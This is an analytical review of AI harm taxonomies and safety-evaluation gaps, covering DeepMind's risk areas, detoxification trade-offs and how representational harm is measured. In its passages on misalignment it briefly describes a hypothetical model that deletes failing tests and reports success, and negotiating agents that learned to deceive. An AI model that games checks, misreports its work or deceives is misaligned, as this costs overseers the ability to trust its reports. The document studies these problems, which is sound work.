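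Chien and Danks illustrate their approach with a conversation in which ChatGPT, asked for famous football players, listed only men. They ask whether the list would make women less inclined to pursue the sport, or make a reader see football as a male activity. Psychologists have questionnaires that might help measure these effects, including a four-item scale of perceived competence and a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. Chien and Danks did not give the questionnaires to users, so the case study identifies possible harms without showing that any occurred.

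Chien and Danks acknowledge that changes in users' minds would be hard to measure. Researchers would have to question users before and after a conversation, without knowing beforehand what it would be about. Some effects might take years to appear and would be difficult to trace to one chat. A company may not know a user's gender or background, and asking raises privacy concerns. Chien and Danks therefore expect researchers to fall back on behaviour as a clue to these changes in many cases.

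Corvi and colleagues reply that the two taxonomies complement each other, since theirs classifies speech acts and Chien and Danks's classifies only perlocutionary effects. This division is useful because annotators can examine a model's sentences while psychologists study how those sentences affect readers.

It does not fully settle the dispute, because Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens as soon as the model produces the output. If every reader rejected a stereotype and nobody felt hurt, Corvi and colleagues would still call it a representational harm, but Chien and Danks would not. Chien and Danks seem to have the better argument here. One could reply that public contempt wrongs people even when it persuades nobody, but the harm would then lie in the content, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a stereotyping sentence had failed to entrench anything.

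Experiments show how much the choice of definition matters. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied errors in photo search, such as a search for "oven" that returns a picture of a woman with no oven in it. They first asked 80 Americans about gender stereotypes for 80 kinds of object, with each person judging only some. For 13 objects, including handbags and ties, more than half of those asked saw a stereotype. For another 18, including keyboards, nobody did, although earlier research had treated the association between men and keyboards as a stereotype.

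The researchers then randomly assigned participants to search results whose errors reinforced a stereotype, violated one or involved no stereotype. Errors that reinforced stereotypes had little immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but they caused negative feelings, especially among women. These errors therefore did much more harm if harm includes feeling demeaned than if it means only changed beliefs.

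The effect on beliefs may have been weak because exposure was brief, and other searches may have stronger effects. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, looking up images of occupations strengthened people's biases. Feelings are also an unreliable guide to harm. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that men tended to consider it more harmful when the software wrongly detected cosmetics in photographs of men than of women. A developer who tried only to minimise such complaints would help preserve the idea that men should not wear make-up.

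### One sentence under both taxonomies

ToxiGen also contains the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing." Suppose a chatbot produces this sentence in reply to a user, and an annotator has to classify it.

The annotator would probably choose erasing from Katzman and colleagues' original six types. She could also choose denying self-identification, since the sentence implies that bisexual people are wrong about themselves, and reifying, since it treats a narrower set of sexual orientations as the only real ones. Another annotator might choose only erasing. The definitions, which were written for tags, are of little help in resolving the difference.

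Corvi and colleagues classify this sentence themselves, and their framework leads to a more detailed record:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What type of act is it? | Erasing |
| What form does it take? | A statement about the world |
| Which pattern does it follow? | Denying that a group exists |
| Which hierarchy does it involve? | Sexual orientation, presented as simpler than it is |
| What is the illocutionary effect? | Different groups appear indistinguishable |
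| What is the perlocutionary effect? | The hierarchy becomes more entrenched |

The annotator can fill in the first five rows by reading the sentence, but has to infer the last row from Corvi and colleagues' theory.

Neither record contains information about the user. A bisexual teenager might feel humiliated by the reply or laugh at it. A parent might believe it and treat a child differently, or might already hold that view. An annotator who sees only the sentence also cannot know whether the user asked for a bigoted character's lines in a play.

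To learn about the effects, researchers could randomly show some people this reply and others a neutral one, then compare their beliefs and feelings. Detecting lasting changes in how participants treat bisexual people would require a much longer follow-up.

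## DeepMind's six risk areas, 2021 and 2022

DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a taxonomy of six risk areas in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Representational harm is only a small part of the taxonomy, which also covers privacy, false information, deliberate misuse, conversation with human-like software, and harm to the environment, jobs and creative work. *The AI risk repository* later used the 2022 version as its starting framework, partly because that version and two related papers were among the most cited in its review.

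Work on the report ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. DeepMind released the first version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), on 8 December 2021. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced it in *Language modelling at scale*, together with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The same 23 researchers then shortened their report for the June 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

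The two versions describe the method differently. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they had collected risks from research, civil society reports and the news, and had added others from their own experience. In 2022 they wrote that they held internal workshops first and reviewed the literature afterwards. The order matters somewhat, because people who already have a list of risks when they review the literature may mostly find support for those risks. Weidinger and colleagues don't report how many workshops they held or which suggestions they dropped.

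In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues label a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there is none yet but they think the risk likely enough to deserve attention.

| Risk area (2022) | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; exclusionary norms; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
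| Information hazards | Leaking sensitive information | Correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from false or poor information | None |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Code for cyber attacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception and manipulation |
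| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to benefits |

### Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion

The four risks in this area come mainly from the training text. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

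p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁).

Training makes a language model assign higher probability to the sequences in its training text. If that text contains insults and stereotypes, improving at this task also makes the model better at reproducing them.

The way a program chooses words can make this worse. Suppose that 70% of comparable sentences in the training text call a doctor "he". A program that draws words at random from the model's distribution will write "he" about 70% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely word will write it every time. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues suggested this effect as a possible cause of exclusionary norms, their term for language that leaves some people outside the normal categories. Their example is a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. They also worried that a model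 would preserve the norms of the time when its training text was collected. For example, a model trained on old enough text might use "queer" only as a slur.

Lower performance, by contrast, comes from missing training text. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that companies have less reason to collect such data when speakers can use a product in English.

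Weidinger and colleagues cite as evidence of stereotypes the finding that GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The figure comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), in which Abid, Farooqi and Zou gave GPT-3 the prompt "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times. They repeated the test for five other religious groups, and no stereotyped noun came up as often for any of them. In another test, 66 of 100 continuations of "Two Muslims walked into a" contained words connected with violence.

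These numbers come from one 2020 model and a few short prompts. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found few violent completions and only a weak anti-Muslim bias in InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had trained to avoid such output. The rate of violent completions rose several-fold when they used common names associated with each religion, and ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT. The 23% figure was good evidence in 2021 that the risk existed, but it can't be used to estimate how often a present-day model would do the same.

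### Information hazards

Weidinger and colleagues take the term "information hazard" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a risk from spreading true information. A model can leak such information because it memorizes and repeats some of its training text. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from web pages without anyone trying to extract them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 0.1% of its output samples were copied word for word, and some of these contained personal details.

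A model can also infer private facts that nobody has published. If it has learned how word choice varies with age or religion among other people, it may guess a user's age or religion from what the user types. Removing a person's data from the training text could prevent some leaks but not these guesses, so in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues suggested limiting the kinds of inference a model may make.

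They add that a false inference can also do harm. An employer who believes one about someone's sexual orientation may discriminate against that person just as if it were true. This harm fits badly in a risk area for true information, and another researcher could reasonably classify it as misinformation.

### Misinformation harms

A language model learns which words are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. Some false sentences in the training text are lies, while others come from jokes or novels, or were true when written but are now out of date. Even perfectly accurate training text would not solve the problem, because a model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may be false.

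Whether a statement is true can also depend on facts outside the text, such as who is speaking and when. "Obama is US president" was true for only eight years. Weidinger and colleagues thought this might set a theoretical limit on models that learn from text alone. They already had examples of a way around this limit, including WebGPT, which searched the web for sources to support its statements.

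The evidence for material harm is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot replied, "I think you should." This is terrible advice but not really a false statement of fact. It fits the risk area because the area also includes "poor quality information", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any bad answer.

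The 2021 version argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely on it. The more accurate model gives one-fiftieth as many wrong answers, so it does more harm only if people act on its answers more than fifty times as often, or use it for decisions where mistakes are more serious. That is quite possible in medicine, since few people would follow medical advice that was wrong half the time.

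### Malicious uses

These risks arise when a person wants to cause harm and a model makes it cheaper or more effective. A model could make email scams more effective, even though sending a million messages already costs very little. In 2021, according to Weidinger and colleagues, most scams opened with an automatic message and a human took over when a victim replied. A model could continue the conversation for several rounds and pick out gullible people before the scammer spent any time on them. Governments could similarly use models to search for dissent, because a model can learn to recognise a type of text from only a few examples.

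The evidence for the risk of disinformation comes partly from a college student who used GPT-3 to write a blog post with little or no editing. The post reached first place on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a model had written it.

A false article can belong to either of two risk areas. It counts as misinformation if the user wanted the truth, and as disinformation, which is a malicious use, if the user wanted to mislead others. The article may be identical in both cases, and readers may form the same false belief.

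Separating misinformation harms from malicious uses makes sense because they need different remedies. Developers can help an honest user by making the model more accurate, for example by having it look up sources. A propagandist will ask for falsehoods, so developers have to restrict access, monitor use or find ways to detect machine-written text.

But intentions are hard to determine. Someone who asks for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may be planning a fraud or a comedy sketch. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that finding out may be impossible or invade the user's privacy. The category can also change as a text circulates. If a propagandist's article ends up in a model's training text, the model may repeat the disinformation to someone who asked an innocent question, and its answer would then be classed as misinformation.

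### Human-computer interaction harms

The fifth area concerns conversational agents, such as chatbots and voice assistants. People tend to respond socially to human-like software even when they know it isn't human, so telling them they are talking to a machine may not prevent this. Users may credit a chatbot with empathy or expertise it lacks, and then rely on it for something like psychotherapy. Some also confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them. A company could use what they reveal to design a more addictive product.

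The assistant's persona can also do harm. As evidence, Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea, which found that all five had female voices, described themselves as beautiful, and suggested "intimacy and subordination". Weidinger and colleagues regard this as a representational harm because it links the role of assistant to women. They list it separately from the stereotypes in their first area because it results from product design as well as training text.

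### Environmental and socioeconomic harms

The last area covers harms common to many technologies. They result from widespread use and depend on markets, so Weidinger and colleagues considered them hard to forecast or to trace to a particular model.

On environmental harm, Weidinger and colleagues inferred that running language models might eventually use more energy than training them. They cited Amazon Web Services, which claimed that running models made up 90% of the demand for machine learning on its cloud, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which put the share at 80–90% of the total workload. They warned that greater efficiency might not help much, because developers could use the energy saved for larger models.

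"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) treats widespread unemployment as unlikely in the short to medium term. It gives more weight to the risk that the new jobs would include a few well-paid ones in technology development and many low-paid ones, such as moderating a model's output. For writers and artists, the risk is that a model could produce a substitute for someone's work without infringing copyright. GPT-2 had already written poems in the style of Robert Frost and Maya Angelou. Another risk is that people without good internet access, suitable equipment or the necessary skills would miss the benefits.

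### How the two versions differ

The 2021 contents list 21 risks. The 2022 abstract gives the same number, but the headings in the paper come to only 20, ten with each label. The difference comes from three changes:

- The 2021 version separated private information from other sensitive information, such as military secrets, and had three information hazards. The 2022 version has two, one for leaks and one for inferences.
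- "Leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions" was a separate risk in 2021. In 2022 it is part of material harm from misinformation.
- The 2021 version had one entry for exploiting users' trust and manipulating them. The 2022 version has two.

This gives 21 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 20. The abstract probably kept the old number by mistake. The discrepancy is minor, but a citation of "21 risks" from the 2022 paper won't match the risks it lists.

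The names of two areas changed in 2022. "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" became "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". Within each area, observed risks now come before anticipated ones, which moved gendered assistants from last to first among the human-computer interaction harms.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed a truthful answer to a question about the most reliable way to kill oneself as an example of an information hazard. The shorter 2022 version omits this example, and its information hazards are mostly about private or confidential facts. Its entry on malicious code also no longer mentions weapons. Neither version has a heading for instructions on making chemical or biological weapons.

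Two labels also changed. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, although the student's blog post and earlier research on machine-written fake news appear in both versions. The definition had changed: in 2021 a risk stayed anticipated if researchers still needed to show "real-world manifestations", while in 2022 evidence in a language model was enough to call it observed, so a student's demonstration could count. Unequal access went from observed to anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues don't explain this, and their 2022 overview table still cites evidence of unequal benefits from large models.

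The "observed" and "anticipated" labels are unreliable in other ways. The risk from gendered assistants counts as observed, although most voice assistants at the time did not use language models. Environmental harm from operating models also counts as observed, although most of the evidence concerned training. Exploitation of users' trust counts as anticipated, although an experiment had already found that people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The reason may be that the chatbot in the experiment was not a large language model.

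The 2021 paper called for "a mitigation strategy" for observed risks, but for anticipated risks it called for further analysis of how likely they were. A developer could take that as permission to leave fraud and cyber attacks for later. The labels describe the evidence available in 2021 and 2022 and don't measure how bad a harm would be. Several of the anticipated harms have since occurred.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

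Weidinger and colleagues state five exclusions. The first is harm from making a model, including the working conditions of people who label data, the supply chain for hardware and the energy used in training. They limit themselves to risks from operating models and refer readers to other researchers for the rest. This boundary is hard to maintain, since their entry on environmental harm begins with the energy used "to train or operate" a model, and its most precise figures, 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Gopher and 552 for GPT-3, are for training.

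They also leave out risks that depend on a specific application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy, because they want to assess the underlying model. Early in development, nobody knows which products will include a model or who will use them. They make an exception for conversational agents in general. Chatbots have since become the usual way to use a language model, so the exception now covers a large share of use.

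The taxonomy excludes models that combine language with images or robotics because they need separate assessments. It also leaves out the benefits of language models because Weidinger and colleagues wanted to map the risks first. They acknowledge that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh both risks and benefits, so the taxonomy alone isn't enough to decide whether a company should release a model.

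Lastly, in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that would require capabilities "several step changes" beyond the best models of the day, including risks from superintelligence. They called their report a snapshot that would need updating. DeepMind revised the taxonomy again in 2023.

Because of this last exclusion, the taxonomy mentions misalignment only in passing. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. The closest entry in the taxonomy is the anticipated risk of manipulation. To support it, Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which two software agents learned to negotiate with each other in ordinary language. The agents also learned to deceive, though nobody had designed them to, because it helped them achieve their goals.

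The omission makes some failures hard to classify. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a program pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail. This is not malicious use, because the engineer had no bad intentions, and the model did not leak information or insult anyone. One could call it overreliance, but that describes the engineer's mistake, not the model's behaviour.

If the model then reported that all the tests had passed, the report would count as misinformation, since that area includes any false output that a user did not maliciously request. But the taxonomy's explanation for misinformation would probably be wrong in this case. The model might have the correct information and still give a false report because training had rewarded reports of success, in which case letting it look up more sources would not help.

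The omission was reasonable for models that did little more than complete text, but it makes the list incomplete as a checklist for a model that can take actions.

### When fixing one risk worsens another

Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should work on the risks together, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Their main example is detoxification, which means training or steering a model to produce fewer insults, threats and slurs. Rae and colleagues say the 2021 report shows such an effect, but the experiments come from two other papers.

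In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages. They trained further versions after removing documents that Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, had scored as toxic. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt. With harmless prompts, the tool rated at least one continuation as probably toxic 44% of the time for the original model and 17% of the time after the strictest filtering. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

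To measure the side effects, they used the model's loss on a text of n words or word pieces:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(w_t | w₁, …, w_t₋₁).

A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised it for both, but more for female actors. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in "White-aligned English". Even before filtering, the loss was higher for African American English (5.53) than for White-aligned English (4.77).

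*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with GPT-2 and other methods. One method uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it writes. It multiplied the model's perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Loss rose by about 0.74 for the first group and 1.46 for the second, roughly twice as much.

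Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data for toxicity classifiers. The people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments are also often about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of abuse. Welbl and colleagues saw this in their most heavily filtered model, where 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective API still scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay".

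The first risk area illustrates the dilemma. GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which Xu and colleagues give as an example of a detoxified system, could talk about Christianity but not about Islam, a problem that a developer who measured only insults would miss.

Hate speech and lower performance are both in that first area, so a developer who reported one combined score for it could miss the trade-off. Other trade-offs are between areas. To detect malicious use, a company may have to examine what its users write, which threatens their privacy. Testing whether a model stereotypes a minority may require collecting more data about that minority's members.

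The loss can also make a harmful filter look harmless. Suppose a developer leaves the model alone and filters its output, and every text has at least a probability ε of getting through. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss on a text of n pieces then rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

If a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about women, the model would hardly ever write about women, but the loss on a text of 100 pieces would barely change, rising by no more than 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05.

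These experiments show that detoxification can harm minorities, but Welbl and colleagues say that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" and that less biased classifiers might reduce it. After filtering, their human raters found similarly low toxicity in outputs for African American and White-aligned English prompts, although the automatic scores had suggested a gap. The models were small even for 2021, with less than a hundredth of Gopher's parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer systems.

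### A developer's list of its own risks

An obvious objection to the taxonomy is that employees of a company that makes language models wrote it. All 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university, and the workshops were internal. DeepMind published the first version on the same day as its own new model. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues described the report as a collaboration "within our own research organisation". They said that it needed more perspectives and that affected communities, among others, should take part.

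They would say in their defence that few outsiders could have done the work. At the time, only a handful of research groups and application developers had access to large models without added safeguards, and training one took a lot of money and skill. Weidinger and colleagues conclude from this that much of the responsibility for addressing the risks falls on developers. The argument is fair, but the same lack of access made it hard for anyone else to check their list.

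The taxonomy discusses flaws in DeepMind's own model, Gopher, and does not read like an attempt to protect the company's reputation. It reports that Gopher links occupations to gender stereotypes, and quotes a finding that it is "straightforward" to get toxic statements out of the model. Five of the taxonomy's authors also worked on the detoxification study by Welbl and colleagues, which found faults in methods DeepMind might have wanted to use.

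The objection is stronger when it concerns scope. The taxonomy leaves out poor conditions for data workers and the energy used in training, which are harms that a developer causes or pays others to cause. The misuse category, by contrast, covers harms caused by other people. No heading covers the power that a few companies may gain from controlling the technology. The 2021 version also states a belief that every risk on the list has "feasible paths to mitigation", which is a convenient conclusion for a company that intends to keep building models. There are innocent explanations, since other researchers had already written about training and every list needs limits. Still, a group that included data workers or authors might have chosen different limits.

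University research can also have conflicts of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, discloses that their research centre receives money from Google and Microsoft, though not directly for that report. Comparing DeepMind's list with lists based on different evidence, such as complaints from the people harmed, is a better check than moving the work to a university.

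## DeepMind's 2023 revision and the gaps in safety testing

DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy covered only text. By 2023, generative AI systems could also make convincing pictures, voices and music, and their video was improving. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, therefore combined the 2022 taxonomy with other researchers' taxonomies for audio, images and generative AI in general. They wanted a list for sorting existing safety tests, and they don't present the taxonomy itself as a new contribution.

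DeepMind's 2023 revision argues that the broad risk areas stay the same for multimodal systems but the harms take new forms. A story can mention a wedding without describing it, but a picture of a wedding has to show particular clothes and customs, and so leaves others out. Harm can also come from combining harmless parts. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless below a photograph of a skunk and abusive below a photograph of a group of people. A filter that checked the words and the picture separately would allow both combinations.

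### The old and new categories

The new scheme still has six areas, with 21 more specific risks below them.

| 2022 | 2023 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity harms | Stereotypes and exclusionary norms merge; gore and child sexual abuse material join hate speech |
| Information hazards | Information and safety harms | Leaks and inferences of private facts merge; dangerous information, such as how to make a biohazard, gets its own entry |
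| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Loss of public trust and pollution of public information get their own entries; material harm loses its entry |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Defamation and help with weapons join the list; surveillance and censorship disappear |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms | Deepfakes of real people and the use of artists' work without consent join the list; gendered assistants lose their entry |
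| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Exploitative data work joins the list; environmental damage now includes damage from developing a model |

As the last row shows, the taxonomy now includes harm to the people who label data and environmental damage from development, reversing a decision that had left the 2022 version open to criticism. It is less clear why the revision drops surveillance and censorship, and Weidinger and colleagues don't explain it. Part of surveillance could fit under privacy, but a government's use of a model to find and delete criticism has no obvious place in the new list.

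Some of the new entries overlap. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe could be an influence operation, defamation or a violation of personal integrity. Weidinger and colleagues use deepfakes as an example of both malicious use and harm to autonomy and integrity.

The 2023 revision still has no entry for misalignment. Its definition of human autonomy harms mentions systems "circumventing meaningful human control", but none of the four risks listed under it is about control, and a 2024 follow-up omits the phrase from the definition. A model that deletes failing tests and reports success is therefore about as hard to classify as it was in 2022.

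### Three layers of testing

The larger change is that Weidinger and colleagues distinguish three layers at which researchers can look for harm. At the capability layer, researchers test the system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens to people who use it. At the systemic impact layer, they study its effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. The idea comes from safety engineering, which holds that checking every component of a complex system doesn't prove the whole is safe.

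The boundaries are gradual. When a tester tries to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, the test shows something about the chatbot's capability (whether it gives them) and about the interaction (how much time and skill the tester needed).

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation in general. The same approach works for false medical information, such as a chatbot's claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. (Together they raise the risk of bleeding.)

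At the capability layer, researchers could ask the chatbot a thousand questions about combinations of medicines and have pharmacists mark the answers. They would report the share of wrong answers, and perhaps whether it was higher in some languages. They could also rate how believable the wrong answers were, since an absurd answer may not deceive anyone. The reference answers would need updating as medical knowledge changes, which it did quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

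At the human interaction layer, researchers would test whether people believe the mistake. They could ask volunteers to advise an imaginary patient, randomly giving some a correct answer from the chatbot and others a false one. They would measure how many volunteers noticed the error, how many passed it on, and how many still believed it after a pharmacist corrected it. They could repeat the experiment with a video of a synthetic doctor, because people in earlier research believed false information more readily on video than in text.

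At the systemic layer, researchers could track hospital admissions for bleeding, trust in doctors, and the amount of false machine-written advice on health websites. Proving that the chatbot had caused any change would be hard. One approach is to compare places with different access to a system, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did when they studied activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers.

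Some invented numbers show why one layer isn't enough. Chatbot A gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and users believe half of its wrong answers. Chatbot B is wrong 4% of the time, but it shows its sources and users believe only a tenth of its wrong answers. The share of questions that leave somebody misled is

A: 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%  B: 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4%.

B looks worse than A in a capability test but better in an experiment with users. If A answers a million medical questions a year and B answers ten million, A misleads people 10,000 times and B 40,000 times, so B does more damage overall.

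### What the 2023 review found

To find out which layers researchers were testing, Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that contained a test or applied a method, such as an experiment with users, and gave results for a generative AI system. They sorted each evaluation by risk area, layer and type of output.

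In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. Three quarters covered text output. Only four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video.

Coverage of the risk areas was also uneven. Evaluations were especially scarce for information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. There were 83 evaluations of representation, but 60 of them covered only text, and 17% of the 83 dealt with associations between occupations and two genders. Religion, age, disability and social class received much less attention.

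Weidinger and colleagues attribute the interest in occupations partly to the reuse of two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias. Researchers had designed them to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Others later used them as general tests of bias, and developers of image tests then copied the focus on gender and occupation. As a result, researchers commonly defined bias, a broad harm, by what a narrow test measured.

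These percentages are based on the number of published evaluations and don't measure the amount or quality of testing. A developer may run one benchmark hundreds of times during training, while a single good study of a labour market may take years. The collection method probably also favoured capability tests, since researchers at an AI company are likely to know more benchmarks than sociological studies. That could explain some of the difference between 85.6% and 5.3%, but hardly all of it.

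### Whether the gaps are closing

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues repeated the exercise with a more systematic search. The team, which overlapped heavily with the first one, searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read developers' technical reports, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations published since 2018.

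Most evaluations still covered text and tested the model in isolation. Four still covered audio, and none covered video. The number of evaluations for representation and toxicity rose to 95, of which 23% measured associations between occupations and two genders. Malicious use replaced information and safety as one of the three areas with the poorest coverage.

The paper appeared in October 2024, but its search ended on 15 December 2023, only two months after the first search. The increase from 83 to 95 may simply reflect a better search. Rauh and colleagues confirm that the gaps existed in 2023 but provide almost no evidence about whether they were shrinking.

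Later work suggests that safety testing still neglects context. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most reduced safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

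Yu and colleagues show how misleading a pass rate can be without information about use. They estimate how often people receive a harmful answer as

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that ask for such content.

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, so it let through sexual prompts at about seven times the rate. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. The formula multiplies the share of prompts let through by the share of queries, which gives 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001 for self-harm and 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. The paper's table lists 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The estimate also leaves out how much damage each answer does, and a single answer about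 self-harm could do far more than many sexual stories.

Three other papers from 2026 describe similar gaps in safety testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises current tests for examining a model's outputs in isolation, and proposes measuring what a malicious person can achieve with a model's help. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that tests with a single prompt and reply still dominate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds broad coverage of risks from agents, which are systems that take actions. However, 34 of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it classifies run in sandboxes, closed environments that may not resemble ordinary use.

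Developers' own reports do not fill the gap either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, because the team searched for outside work on each topic but gave developers' reports a zero for any topic they left out.

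Developers' average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had reported these figures before, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the decline. An employee of one company told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Reporting on bias recovered somewhat, from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

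The later reviews can't be compared directly with the 85.6% from 2023 because they sort tests differently. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left effects on people and society out of their study, and Yu and colleagues sorted benchmarks by how well researchers understand the risk. It is unclear from these counts whether testing of audio and video has caught up.

### Harms that build up over many exchanges

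If a chatbot tells a lonely user "I enjoyed talking to you" every evening for six months, and the user gradually stops calling friends, the conversations may have done harm even though each reply would pass a safety test. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls such effects interaction harms and gives examples including unhealthy attachment, manipulation and overreliance.

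They give two reasons why a test of single replies misses these harms. In some cases each reply is harmless and the damage comes from repetition, as with the lonely user. In others the worrying behaviour appears only after several exchanges. Ibrahim and another group of colleagues found, for example, that models' expressions of emotion or of a relationship with the user were disproportionately common later in a conversation. Longer tests exist, but most involve a user who is trying to make the model misbehave.

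Ibrahim and colleagues also object that existing tests treat all users alike. Models adapt to what they infer about a user, and the same reply may affect a doctor and a frightened patient differently. Kong's *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that assume adult users. In her small test, three filter models failed to flag about half of 65 unsafe prompts about schoolwork, most of them requests for help with cheating.

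Their third complaint is that a test of outputs can identify manipulative language but cannot establish whether it changed anyone's decision. To find that out, researchers have to measure people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that they:

- build realistic scenarios around what users want and how they work with the model, from delegating a task to chatting without a goal;
- state how a particular behaviour might affect a user, then measure changes in beliefs, feelings and actions;
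- choose between controlled experiments, records of real conversations and simulated users.

Each source of evidence in the last step has drawbacks. Experiments can establish causes but are expensive, and researchers can't ethically make volunteers dependent on a chatbot. Records of real conversations are plentiful, but companies hold most of them and they contain private information. Language models can simulate users cheaply and without risk to anyone, but they tend to portray marginalised groups simplistically.

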